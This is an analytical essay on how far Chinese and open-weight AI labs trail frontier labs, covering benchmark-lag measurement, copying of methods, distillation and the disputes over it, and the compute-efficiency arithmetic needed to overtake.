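If the trend lines are extended, Chinese models pass American ones in late 2027 on the Intelligence Index, but the ECI lines never cross. Neither forecast is strong evidence, since a gap can close quickly for a while and then settle, as in the steady-gap model. K3 doesn't seem to have broken the Chinese ECI trend, since thezvi notes in *On Kimi K3* that its preliminary score was exactly on the existing line.

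SemiAnalysis's statement therefore still holds on ECI, where K3 was about five months behind, but looks doubtful on the Intelligence Index. SemiAnalysis's founder, Dylan Patel, wrote after the release that a talented small team and strong research had made up for much of the compute deficit.

### What happens to the gap after a release

A backward-looking lag is smallest on the day a lab releases a model. It then grows by a day every day until the lab releases something better. The gap in points can also widen suddenly. By 6 August, Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 first, with a score of 63. K3's distance from the top had grown from three points to about six in three weeks, although a small part of that came from an update that raised scores slightly.

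Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came closer on one measure, the Intelligence Index. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that it scored 55 when it came out on 23 October. Only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, with 58, while Claude Fable 5.1, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon all scored 53. No open-weight model had done so well against the frontier before.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures how far behind open-weight models were on the day their weights became public, counting from the release of the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as high on the Progress Index. K3.1 Pro scored the same as Fable 5.1, which had come out on 1 September, so it was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind. Customers had been able to use K3.1 Pro through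 Moonshot's own service since 23 October, when it was only 52 days behind.

The date on which lag is measured affects comparisons between labs, because a lab's lag is smallest on the day it releases a model and grows until its next release. Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro 99 days after K3. If it launched a model every 99 days and was 52 days behind at each launch, its lag would range from 52 to 151 days and average about 100.

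Raschka's lags for earlier models are 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and 95 for K3. Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind when it came out on 1 December 2026. Taken together, the lags for open-weight models show no clear trend. But neither Meta nor Amazon, which runs one of the world's largest cloud businesses, is short of compute, so their lags are weak evidence about labs that are. For the Chinese models alone, the lag on this index narrowed from 130 days to 95 and then 64, though this is based on three models that Raschka picked as major releases.

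The same data provide a rough check on the forecast. K3.1 Pro scored higher on the Progress Index than Fable 5, which came out on 9 June, so Moonshot took four and a half months to pass it. scaling01 put Fable 5's ECI at 160, just below Mythos Preview's, and did not expect Moonshot to reach 161 before late December. Moonshot may therefore have been about two months ahead of the forecast. But K3 did better on Artificial Analysis's tests than on Epoch AI's, and the same may be true of K3.1 Pro.

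Averaging over a longer period smooths out the swings. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) reports Epoch AI's four-month average for early 2026, up from three months in October 2025. This rise is consistent with the narrowing in Raschka's figures, because Edwards and Emberson wrote before K3 came out. They also found an average gap of 8 ECI points, which the frontier usually takes almost seven months to gain. The lag in months can be short even when the gap in capability is large, for example if the leaders have just made a big jump.

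SemiAnalysis reached a more dramatic result in August 2026 by measuring how long open-weight models took to match the first closed model of each era. It found that the time had halved with every era. In the reasoning era it took 8.5 months. In the agentic era, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six. But this method compares open-weight models with a fixed earlier model, not with the current frontier. On the day K2.6 came out, GPT-5.4 Pro was already about 6 ECI points ahead of it, according to Epoch AI's scores. The shorter times are good evidence that methods spread more quickly, but much weaker evidence that followers are getting closer to the frontier.

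### How a lag can mislead

The most common mistake is to compare scores from different versions of an index. K3 scored 57 on the Intelligence Index in July, and K3.1 Pro scored 55 in October. In November Artificial Analysis' *Kimi* listed K3.1 Pro at 46. Artificial Analysis had replaced several tests with harder ones, so the lower scores don't mean that Moonshot's newer model was worse than its old one. K3 scored 85.0% on version 2.1 of Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* lists its score on version 4.0 as 12.6%. Raschka keeps scores from different versions apart for this reason and records the date of each. A lab's distance from the best model on the same version can be compared over time, though even that may change if the new tests suit one lab better.

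Labs can also raise a model's score on a public benchmark by training it on practice tasks that closely resemble the test, without improving it much at anything else. Epoch AI cites some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more aggressively, in which case published lags are too short. Similarly, K3 may score higher than Fable 5 on SemiAnalysis's own selection of benchmarks, but the firm's staff still preferred Fable 5 for their daily work, partly because Anthropic had built better products around it. New tests and tests with secret questions are harder to prepare for, so a trailing lab's results on those deserve more weight.

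Comparing only released models understates the gap, because the leaders have stronger models they have not released. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February, six weeks before its limited release. If that was the same model, scaling01's forward-looking lag rises from 8.6 months to about ten. scaling01 also suspects that American labs test for safety more thoroughly before a release, which could add another month. SemiAnalysis replies that such delays are not new. It assumes that Mythos finished training in mid-February, 114 days before Anthropic released Fable 5, whereas OpenAI released GPT-4 218 days after training it. So the true gap is probably larger than the public one, but when the public gap shrinks, the true gap may be shrinking too.

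A lab that matches the frontier in one field can be mistaken for one that matches it in general. K3 ranked first for web-page code by human preference, with 1,679 points to Fable 5's 1,631, and was the first Chinese model to lead that ranking. Its poor results in mathematics came the same week. A lead in one field is still useful to the lab, because a model that excels at one valuable task can attract customers, but it is little evidence of whether the lab could lead overall.

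A score also leaves out the cost of running the model. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch et al., 2025) points out that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks has come from using more expensive models, so scores can give a distorted picture of capability per dollar. K3 did fairly well on cost, at $0.94 per task on the Intelligence Index, against $1.04 for GPT-5.6 Sol, $1.80 for Opus 4.8 and $2.75 for Fable 5. But on the test of long office projects it took about 2.5 times as long per task as Fable 5, and Ball found that it produced a lot of text and might not be cheap to run. Prices also include the lab's profit or loss, so they are only a rough guide to how much compute each answer takes. Compute per answer is important for a lab with little compute, because the lab may match a leader's score and still be unable to serve many users.

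### What counts as overtaking

A trailing lab has overtaken the leaders if it meets all of these conditions:

1. Its best public model scores higher than every rival's on at least two broad indices with different tests, using the same version of each index for all models, and by more than the margin of error.
2. It is not far behind in any major field, such as mathematics or programming, and its model does not need several times as much money or time per task.
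3. It is still ahead after each of the leading labs has released its next flagship model.

The third condition deals with most of the problem of hidden models, because the leaders' next release is likely to include whatever they had in reserve. Checking this condition shouldn't take long, since SemiAnalysis found that OpenAI and Anthropic had been releasing a model every 51 days on average since the agentic era began.

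This rule is strict, and even the leading labs often fail it, because first place on these indices changes hands so often. A lab that occasionally takes first place and loses it at the next release has only caught up. Even that would be a large change for Moonshot, whose K3.1 Pro was three points short of first place on the Intelligence Index in October and had 337 points on the Progress Index on 3 December, against 368 for Claude Fable 5.2.

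## How the gap was closed and what that leaves behind

Two labs with the same score can have very different prospects, depending on how they caught up. Suppose one lab heard that a rival had built a reasoning model and worked out for itself how to train one, while another lab trained its model on text that the rival's model had written. If the rival went out of business, the first lab could apply its method to its next model, but the second would have to find another source of text or learn the method. Most trailing labs have probably done some of both, and they rarely disclose how much.

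### Copying a method

In late 2020, Google DeepMind announced that AlphaFold 2 could predict the three-dimensional shapes of proteins far better than earlier programs. Other researchers knew the outline of its design, but not the details or how Google DeepMind had trained it. Within seven months, a small academic team had built a similar program, RoseTTAFold. The two programs can be compared by TM-score, which measures how closely a predicted shape matches the real one. On proteins from a prediction contest, RoseTTAFold averaged about 80% and AlphaFold 2 averaged 90%. Epoch AI estimates that training RoseTTAFold took 1.4 × 10²¹ operations, roughly half as many as AlphaFold 2.

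RoseTTAFold used less compute than AlphaFold 2 but also performed worse, so these figures don't show that the academics used compute more efficiently. Ho guesses that AlphaFold 2 was more efficient. The academics more clearly gained know-how, because they had to find their own solutions to everything the outline left open. Google DeepMind didn't publish the details of AlphaFold 2 until the day the RoseTTAFold paper came out. In 2023 the academics' laboratory adapted RoseTTAFold into RFdiffusion, a program that designs new proteins.

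Reasoning models spread even faster. OpenAI announced o1 on 12 September 2024 and hid most of the model's reasoning from users. *O1 Replication Journey* (Huang, Zou et al., 2024) compares seven attempts to copy o1 in the ten weeks after the announcement, including one by Moonshot and an early version of DeepSeek's R1. Ho heard that Anthropic had reproduced the method within about two weeks, though OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it.

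Most of these labs disclosed too little for outsiders to tell whether they had rediscovered how to train a reasoning model or had simply trained on o1's answers. Huang and colleagues scored each project out of 100 for how fully its developers disclosed their data, methods and tests. They gave their own two projects 76 and 79, and none of the others more than 33.

An announcement helps rivals even if it contains no technical detail, because it changes what they conclude from a failed experiment. Suppose that researchers give an idea a 10% chance of working, and that even a good idea fails its first small test 70% of the time. After one failure, the chance that the idea is good drops to about 7%, and they will probably move on. If they know that a rival has made the idea work, they will change the set-up and try again.

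DeepSeek's researchers had failures of this kind with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training makes the successful attempts more likely. According to their paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the method repeatedly failed on two fairly small models, with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), but worked once they moved to models with 32 billion or more. A lab that doubted that the method could work at all might have given up before then.

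A hint also shortens the list of things to try. If exactly one of ten possible methods works, a lab that tries them in random order needs 5.5 attempts on average, but only two if a rival's announcement rules out seven of them.

Labs trying to match o1 seem to have lacked the method rather than anything in o1's output. DeepSeek tried reinforcement learning on a mathematics model that Alibaba had released in August 2024, a month before o1, so the model's training data could not have included o1's reasoning. The resulting model solved 22.3% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own fine-tuned version.

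Nobody has measured how much copying saves an AI lab. The closest figure that Ho found comes from research on other industries. When firms working on similar technology raise their research spending by 10%, a firm's own market value rises by 2–3%. That effect is far too small to make up for a tenfold gap, though it isn't a measure of compute. Copying also works in both directions, since some researchers have moved from OpenAI to Mistral AI and others from universities with little compute to the leading labs.

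### Why it takes research to copy research

The economists Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal developed the idea of absorptive capacity in two papers in 1989 and 1990. They argued that a firm's research produces new knowledge and also the ability to recognise and use other firms' discoveries. Leaving out what firms learn from universities and governments, their 1989 model is:

new knowledge = own research + γ × θ × rivals' research

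θ is the share of rivals' research that leaks out. γ is the share of the leak that the firm can use, and it rises with the firm's own research. The harder the outside knowledge is to learn, the more γ depends on that research.

Suppose the leader does 10 units of research a year and half of it leaks out. Suppose a follower that does M units of its own research can use a share M / (M + 1) of the leak, a formula invented for this example. A follower that does no research learns nothing. One that does one unit gains 1 + ½ × 5 = 3.5 units of knowledge, and one that does two units gains 2 + ⅔ × 5 = 5.3. The second unit of research adds 1.8 units of knowledge instead of one because it also makes the lab better at copying. If the leader then revealed nothing, the two followers would gain only what their own research produced, which is one unit and two units a year.

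So if a lab reproduced a frontier method within months, it probably already had people who could judge the idea, run the experiments and fix what went wrong. Those people remain useful after the leader stops publishing. This is the best support for the staging argument so far, but recognising a good idea is easier than having it first, and the leaders have absorptive capacity too. Cohen and Levinthal also based their work on manufacturers, which could not download a rival's product and study it the way AI labs can with open-weight models.

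They warned that a firm that stops investing in its own research in a fast-moving field may later fail to see which new ideas matter, because absorptive capacity builds on what the firm already knows. A lab that relies on a rival's outputs instead of its own experiments runs this risk.

### How distillation works

To distil a model, a lab collects a large set of problems and has a stronger model, the teacher, answer them. The lab discards answers that are wrong or badly written, then trains its own model, the student, to predict the remaining answers piece by piece.

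Strict distillation transfers more information per example than training on the teacher's text alone. Suppose the teacher gives "so" a 60% chance of being the next word, "therefore" 30% and "but" 10%. In strict distillation, the student learns to match all three probabilities. A student trained only on text is given just the word the teacher produced, so it needs more examples to learn the same probabilities.

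DeepSeek published one of the clearest demonstrations with R1. Its researchers collected 800,000 examples, most of them generated by R1, and trained several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 on them. Epoch AI's essay calls this distillation in the strict sense, but *DeepSeek-R1* mentions only training on the examples, which a lab could also do with text from a rival's model. The table shows the percentage of problems each model solved on AIME, MATH (competition problems, mostly easier than AIME's) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions).

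| Model | Parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 671 billion, 37 billion of them active at a time | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

The largest student kept 91% of R1's score on AIME and 87% on GPQA Diamond. The smallest kept 86% on MATH but only 36% on AIME, so distillation's apparent success depends heavily on the test. DeepSeek also trained the 32-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning alone, for more than 10,000 steps. It reached only 47.0% on AIME, 26 points below the distilled version, so distillation was a much better use of limited compute for a lab with a small model.

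Ho's guess that distillation narrows the compute gap by a factor of several rests on three comparisons. In the Qwen results, distillation reduced the compute needed several-fold on GPQA and by far more on MATH, so a single test is a poor guide. Olmo 3, an American open-weight model, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as much text, but distillation was only part of its training. OpenAI's "mini" models, which are distilled from larger ones, may have several times fewer parameters, and people comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time. None of these comparisons measures compute directly, so Ho's estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

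Distillation can also weaken a model in areas the examples don't cover. The mini models do worse on questions that require a lot of factual knowledge. When Huang and colleagues trained a Qwen model on o1-style reasoning, experts rated its general answers higher, but its accuracy on one set of factual questions fell from 69% to 63%. One reason was that its answers had begun to include fake searches with invented results.

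Most of the benefit of training on another model's outputs goes to followers, because a model learns less from a weaker one. But followers' models can also be useful to other labs. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* gives the example of Thinking Machines, an American lab that used text generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to begin fine-tuning its model Inkling. Moonshot's open release made this legal, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to train competitors. A leading lab could do the same whenever an open-weight model was better than its own at something.

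### The dispute over Chinese labs

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese labs of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models in breach of its terms. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of them, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. The labs had mainly sought skills in programming, reasoning and using software tools. Anthropic, which supports export controls on chips, concluded that the labs' progress depended "in significant part" on American models.

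Nathan Lambert, a researcher who worked on Olmo 3, analyzed the figures in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*. He estimated that MiniMax and Moonshot had together obtained 150 to 400 billion tokens (words or parts of words). That was enough to improve a model noticeably, since Olmo 3's fine-tuning data came to 20 billion tokens. DeepSeek's share was too small to matter much. Lambert also noted that more text doesn't always help, because researchers have often found that a particular teacher model's outputs make a student model worse.

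The American government went further in September. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and called distillation the core of their strategy, "not merely a supplement".

The NSA, CISA and the FBI list twelve models that they say DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, the model R1 is based on. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, but DeepSeek had already released R1 that January. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3. Even so, o1, the model that R1 nearly matched, isn't on the list, so it doesn't explain how DeepSeek caught up in reasoning.

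The agencies also wrote that Moonshot had used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert says he thinks Fable 5 probably had no effect on K3 because there was too little time. Anthropic had released Fable 5 only 37 days before Moonshot announced K3. Both claims could be true if Moonshot collected the data but gained little from it.

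China's foreign ministry called the accusations of theft "groundless", according to *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026). AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters story, describes talks in July at which Chinese regulators told American officials that distillation was a standard way to develop AI. The regulators were open to acting against theft of intellectual property, but made no firm commitments. An American official told Reuters that Washington considered distillation the main reason the gap had narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, saying that engineering, algorithms, data and model design had contributed too.

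Michiel Bakker, a researcher at MIT and Google DeepMind, wrote that K3's results seemed "impossible to explain through distillation alone", according to The Decoder. He wrote this within days of the launch, when most of the scores came from Moonshot, but he had no obvious reason to flatter a competitor. Another explanation is more efficient attention, the part of a model that relates each piece of text to the rest. An analyst told Osmonbekov that Chinese labs, short of chips, had found ways to cut the complexity of those calculations tenfold.

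It may no longer be possible to say exactly how much any lab has borrowed from other labs' models. DeepSeek trained V3's base model on web pages and e-books, and says it did not deliberately add text from OpenAI's models in the final phase of that training. But *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that some of the web pages contained many answers written by those models, so any lab that trains on recent web pages now distils other labs' models a little by accident.

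Distillation probably gave the Chinese labs a real boost, particularly in programming and tool use, but wasn't the main cause of their progress. To support their stronger claim, the American agencies would need evidence of how much worse the models would have been without distillation. R1 is evidence against that claim, because DeepSeek got most of its reasoning ability from a kind of training that relies little on text from a teacher model.

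### Can a student pass its teacher?

A common objection to the staging argument is that a lab can never surpass a model by distilling from it. Huang and colleagues wrote that a distilled model is always limited by its teacher, and *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) repeats the claim without testing it. The experiment by Huang and colleagues is weak evidence either way. Their distilled model solved 13 of 30 AIME problems, one more than OpenAI's o1-preview, but *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024) points out that the teacher was actually o1-mini, which solved 21.

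The teacher's ability isn't necessarily a ceiling for the student. A perfect imitation would make the same mistakes, but a lab can remove them from the training data. R1 solved 79.8% of AIME problems on a single attempt, and 90.0% at least once in 64 attempts. A lab could check the answers and train a student on only the correct ones, including solutions to problems that the teacher usually gets wrong. It could also combine teachers with different strengths.

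Reinforcement learning goes further because it rewards correct answers, however little they resemble the teacher's. In DeepSeek's version, the model attempts each problem 16 times, and each attempt gets a score:

score = (reward − average reward of the 16) / spread of the 16 rewards

The spread is the standard deviation. If four attempts are correct and earn a reward of 1, and the rest earn 0, the correct ones score +1.73 and the others −0.58. Training then makes attempts like the correct ones more likely and attempts like the others less likely. DeepSeek used this method to raise an early version of R1's score on AIME from 15.6% to 77.9% without giving it worked examples to imitate.

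If all 16 attempts fail, they all earn the same reward and the model learns nothing. *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (2025) gives this as the reason developers often distil first. A model that solves a type of problem once in a thousand attempts has a 1.6% chance of at least one success in 16. If distillation raises its success rate to 5%, that chance becomes 56%. After learning from the teacher's examples, the model can surpass the teacher by learning from its own attempts.

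R1's training shows how much reinforcement learning can matter. For the final version, DeepSeek first trained the model on a few thousand examples written in a readable, conversational style. This made it better at following instructions, but it scored only 59.0% on AIME, 19 points below the early version. Reinforcement learning then raised its score to 74.0%, and later stages raised it to 79.8%.

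Researchers have since combined the two steps in on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own attempts and the teacher rates them word by word. *Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned* (2026) reports that a student with 8 billion parameters averaged 76.1% on six tests, compared with 73.8% for its 30-billion-parameter teacher. The student scored below the teacher when trained with the ordinary form of on-policy distillation.

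This is good evidence against a strict ceiling, but the student was at less of a disadvantage than it seems. The teacher, one of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for each word, so the student did more computation per word. A student with 4 billion parameters beat the same teacher on two tests, but not on average.

Two other experiments show that a good teacher can also do harm. In *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026), one student gained 16 percentage points and came to behave much like its teacher. Another increasingly produced text that its teacher rated highly, but this text consisted of a few abnormal patterns, and the student did not learn to reason like the teacher. *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026) compared two equally accurate teachers, both at about 59%. One wrote much shorter solutions, and learning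 from it lowered the student's accuracy from 59.0% to 56.9%, probably because the solutions left out steps the student needed.

A student can therefore pass its teacher if a program can check its answers, it sometimes succeeds at the start, and the underlying model is capable enough. The lab also needs compute. DeepSeek trained an early version of R1 for 10,400 steps of 512 attempts each. That is 5.3 million attempts, nearly seven times the number of examples in DeepSeek's distillation set. As Lambert points out, generating the attempts takes most of the compute in reinforcement learning, and a lab can't use another model's attempts instead. Distillation saves a trailing lab compute in reaching its teacher's level, but to go further the lab needs compute, its scarcest resource.

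A student model can surpass its teacher and still trail the frontier, because the frontier advances while the student trains. In the three months that a training run might take, the frontier gains about 3.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so a student that only matches its teacher starts out about that far behind.

### If the leader's help stopped

If the leading labs kept their best models to themselves, a trailing lab would still have its trained models, the text it had already collected, its training software and its staff. But it would lose a cheap source of training examples for new skills.

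Beren Millidge, whose company Zyphra also distils from other models, argues in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) that this would not slow Chinese labs much. Western labs pay experts to write out solutions, and Chinese labs could do the same at home, though it would be slower and more expensive. They could also have a model attempt each problem many times and train it on its best attempts. Millidge thinks the harder part of reinforcement learning is building varied practice tasks and reliable ways to check the answers, which a lab has to do for itself anyway.

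Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* also predicts only a temporary setback, but one that would hurt independent labs more than large technology companies with plenty of their own data. The independent labs include Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai, which are among the labs with the least compute.

Lambert thinks distillation has become less important overall as labs do more reinforcement learning, but is still very useful when a model moves into a new field. His example is a physics benchmark on which American labs are far ahead. This weakens the staging argument, because a lab that wants to overtake has to be first in some new field or with some new method, where it will have no stronger model to distill from.

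Some trailing labs may depend more on one another than on American models. AI Proem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs* reports that, according to staff at Chinese labs, many of their models build on DeepSeek's open releases. One said that months of experiments could achieve less than waiting for the next DeepSeek release. The staff also described a market in second-hand data. In their example, a leading lab pays about $10 million for a set of expert answers that it alone can use for one or two months, and Chinese labs then buy part of the set for $1–2 million.

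These accounts are hearsay, and AI Proem also cites evidence against them. For example, Moonshot made Kimi K2.5 by training its own Kimi K2 base model on about 15 trillion more tokens, which a lab that was just waiting for DeepSeek would be unlikely to do. But if the accounts are even partly right, several labs that seem to be catching up separately may all depend on DeepSeek for new base models, and DeepSeek is itself short of compute.

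### Telling borrowed capability from know-how

The most widely discussed clues are weak. Some Chinese models respond that they are Claude when asked, and analysts have traced other models' characteristic words and phrases to OpenAI or Google. These clues show where some of the training text came from, but not how much of the models' ability depended on it.

Scores from each stage of training are more useful. If a lab reports how its model did before and after reinforcement learning, as DeepSeek did for R1, outsiders can see how much the lab's own training added. A large gain on problems that the teacher models also did poorly on is a good sign. If a lab publishes only final scores, outsiders can't rule out that nearly all of the model's ability came from the examples it started from.

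New kinds of tests can also help show whether a lab has know-how of its own. Distilled models tend to do best on skills that their developers deliberately collected examples of, so a lab with its own know-how should do better on tests that nobody had seen when it trained its model. K3's results raise some doubt about Moonshot's know-how, because the model was close to the frontier in programming and tool use, the skills that Moonshot had allegedly taken from Claude, but far behind on the hardest FrontierMath problems. However, Moonshot may have put its limited compute into the skills that customers pay for.

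It also matters whether other researchers adopt the lab's methods. Many research groups now use DeepSeek's version of reinforcement learning, including the group that compared the two teachers above. A lab whose papers describe only how it filtered another model's answers has shown less skill, although filtering well also takes some.

Timing can also show that a lab depends on a leader's models. Anthropic reports that when it released a new model while MiniMax was collecting data, MiniMax switched nearly half of its requests to that model within 24 hours. A lab that gains a new skill only after a leader's model has it, and usually within a few months, is probably borrowing it. A lab can't have learned a skill from the leader's public models if it had the skill before they did.

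The best test of a lab's know-how would be to cut off its access to models like Claude and see whether it kept up its pace. Anthropic said in February 2026 that it was strengthening its defences, and Moonshot's lag on the Progress Index still fell from 95 days with K3 to 64 with K3.1 Pro. This isn't strong evidence of know-how, because according to the American agencies Moonshot was still collecting data from Claude in June or July.

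## Calculating the efficiency advantage needed to overtake

Know-how lets a trailing lab overtake only if it makes up for the chips the lab lacks. Since effective compute is compute multiplied by compute efficiency, the trailing lab has more of it than the leader when

trailing lab's efficiency ÷ leader's efficiency > leader's compute ÷ trailing lab's compute

Under the break-even rule, a lab with a third of the leader's compute has to be more than three times as efficient to overtake it, a lab with a fifth more than five times, and a lab with a tenth more than ten times. The rule assumes that effective compute alone determines how capable a model is. It also assumes that an efficiency gain multiplies effective compute by the same factor in small and large training runs, which is often false.

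The efficiency advantage needed to overtake also grows if the leader's compute grows faster than the trailing lab's. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. If the leader keeps up that pace and the trailing lab's compute only triples each year, a leader with 10 times as much compute would have almost 17 times as much a year later. A trailing lab that had gone ahead by being 11 times as efficient would then fall behind again unless its efficiency advantage grew by about 50%.

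### Turning a lag into an efficiency gap

A lab's lag can be converted into a gap in effective compute. If the leader's effective compute grows by a factor of G each year, then

gap in effective compute = G^(lag in months / 12)

Suppose G is 12, as it is when a lab's compute grows fourfold a year and its efficiency threefold. Four months is a third of a year, and the cube root of 12 is 2.3, so the leader has 2.3 times as much effective compute as a lab four months behind. If the leader has ten times as much compute, the lab behind must already be 10 / 2.3 = 4.4 times as efficient as the leader.

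| Compute ratio | Advantage needed to draw level | Advantage the lab already has if it is four months behind | Factor still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 1 | 3 | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| 5 to 1 | 5 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| 10 to 1 | 10 | 4.4 | 2.3 |

The missing factor depends only on the lag. Moonshot has reported a 2.5-fold efficiency gain for Kimi K3, which would close a 2.3-fold gap only if the leaders had made no gains of their own while Moonshot was developing the model.

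G is very uncertain, mainly because nobody knows how fast efficiency improves. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Ho guesses that better algorithms and data cut the compute needed for a given capability about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold. The older estimate is threefold. The next table combines these rates with fivefold growth in training compute, again for a lab with a tenth of the leader's compute.

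| Efficiency growth per year | G | Gap at a four-month lag | Advantage the lab already has | Lag of a lab that is only as efficient as the leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 10 | 2.2 | 4.6 | 12 months |
| 3-fold | 15 | 2.5 | 4.1 | 10 months |
| 10-fold | 50 | 3.7 | 2.7 | 7 months |
| 50-fold | 250 | 6.3 | 1.6 | 5 months |

The last column is the time the leader takes to multiply its effective compute by ten, which is also how far behind a lab with a tenth of the compute and no efficiency advantage would be. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average since 2023, so if Ho's best guess is right, a typical Chinese lab with a tenth of the leader's compute has been about as efficient as the leader. That would be an achievement for a lab that has to copy many of its methods, but the lab would still need almost all of the tenfold efficiency advantage required to overtake.

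Some evidence supports the faster rates. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates from models released between 2023 and 2025 that the compute needed to match a given capability fell 16- to 60-fold a year. Such estimates come from fitting a line through a few models, and Ho warns that they can be very noisy. They also measure how quickly compute requirements fall for capabilities that some lab has already reached, which may be faster than the frontier's own progress.

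Measuring the gap in months can also understate it. With G at 15, the eight-point gap that Edwards and Emberson found for open-weight models corresponds to a 4.7-fold gap in effective compute, while their four-month lag implies a 2.5-fold gap. Points are the better basis for the calculation when the leader has just made a large jump.

The advantage needed also differs by field. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model at cybersecurity, was six to seven months behind the closed models. If effective compute in that field also grows 15-fold a year, Z.ai needs another four- to fivefold gain there.

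### Which compute to count

A lab with a tenth of the leader's total compute may put much more than a tenth as much compute into its next model. In the example below, the leader has a split like OpenAI's, with half of its compute serving users and a tenth of its R&D compute going into final training runs. The trailing lab's split is made up, but it is consistent with Epoch AI's finding that final runs also account for a minority of R&D compute at MiniMax and Z.ai.

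| Use of compute | Leader | Trailing lab | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 100 | 10 | 10 to 1 |
| Serving users | 50 | 2 | 25 to 1 |
| All R&D | 50 | 8 | 6.3 to 1 |
| Final training runs | 5 | 2 | 2.5 to 1 |

To match the leader's next model, this lab needs to be only 2.5 times as efficient in training, because the leader's final run uses 2.5 times as much compute. But the lab has 6 units of compute left for experiments, against the leader's 45, so it will find it harder to make the improvements that the following model will need. The ratio of R&D compute matters more for a lead that lasts longer than one release.

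The leader can also quickly increase its final-run compute relative to the trailing lab's, because it has much more experimental compute to move into final runs. Moving a ninth of it would double the compute in the leader's final runs, and the trailing lab would then have to be five times as efficient instead of 2.5.

Real compute ratios vary just as widely. According to Epoch AI's incomplete figures for 2025, Anthropic spent about 29 times as much on R&D compute as MiniMax and 23 times as much as Z.ai. The estimated gap in training compute between o1 and R1 is only tenfold.

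When a trailing lab estimates its compute gap, it is safer to compare against the largest training run the leader has enough compute to do, because the leader's best model may have come from a smaller run. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, and that GPT-5 still did better on a range of benchmarks. A trailing lab would have found a smaller gap by comparing its own run with GPT-5's than with GPT-4.5's, but OpenAI clearly had the chips for another run as large as GPT-4.5's.

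### What a saving from distillation is worth

Training-compute figures usually cover only the model itself. If a lab distils from a stronger "teacher" model, the figure leaves out the compute used to train the teacher, so the lab looks very efficient. The lab really is efficient at catching up to the teacher, because it needs fewer chips to do so. But it is a mistake to multiply that reduction in compute by the lab's other efficiency gains and conclude that the lab will overtake the teacher.

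Suppose the leader's public model was trained with 100 units of effective compute, and a trailing lab has 10 units of compute. The trailing lab's own methods make each of its units worth three of the leader's, and distillation multiplies that value by four. The trailing lab then has 10 × 3 × 4 = 120 units of effective compute, which appears to put it 20% ahead.

But the fourfold saving applies only to abilities the teacher already has. Reaching the teacher's level takes 100 / 12, or about 8.3, of the lab's 10 units. Each of the remaining 1.7 units adds only three units of effective compute, so the lab ends up at 105. If the leader's effective compute grows twelvefold a year, its next model four months later is at about 230. Matching that model without a new teacher would take the lab 8.3 + 130 / 3, or about 52 units of compute, five times what it has. Applying the fourfold saving all the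 way to 230 would wrongly give 230 / 12, or about 19 units.

Real training isn't this simple, because a student can surpass its teacher by learning which of its own answers are correct, as small students did in *Dr. OPD* (2026). But the lab still needs its own compute and methods to go beyond the teacher. Epoch AI's essay similarly argues that if nobody has trained a model with more than 10²⁵ operations, distillation reduces the compute needed to reach existing capabilities but does not let a lab reach higher ones with 10²⁵ operations of its own.

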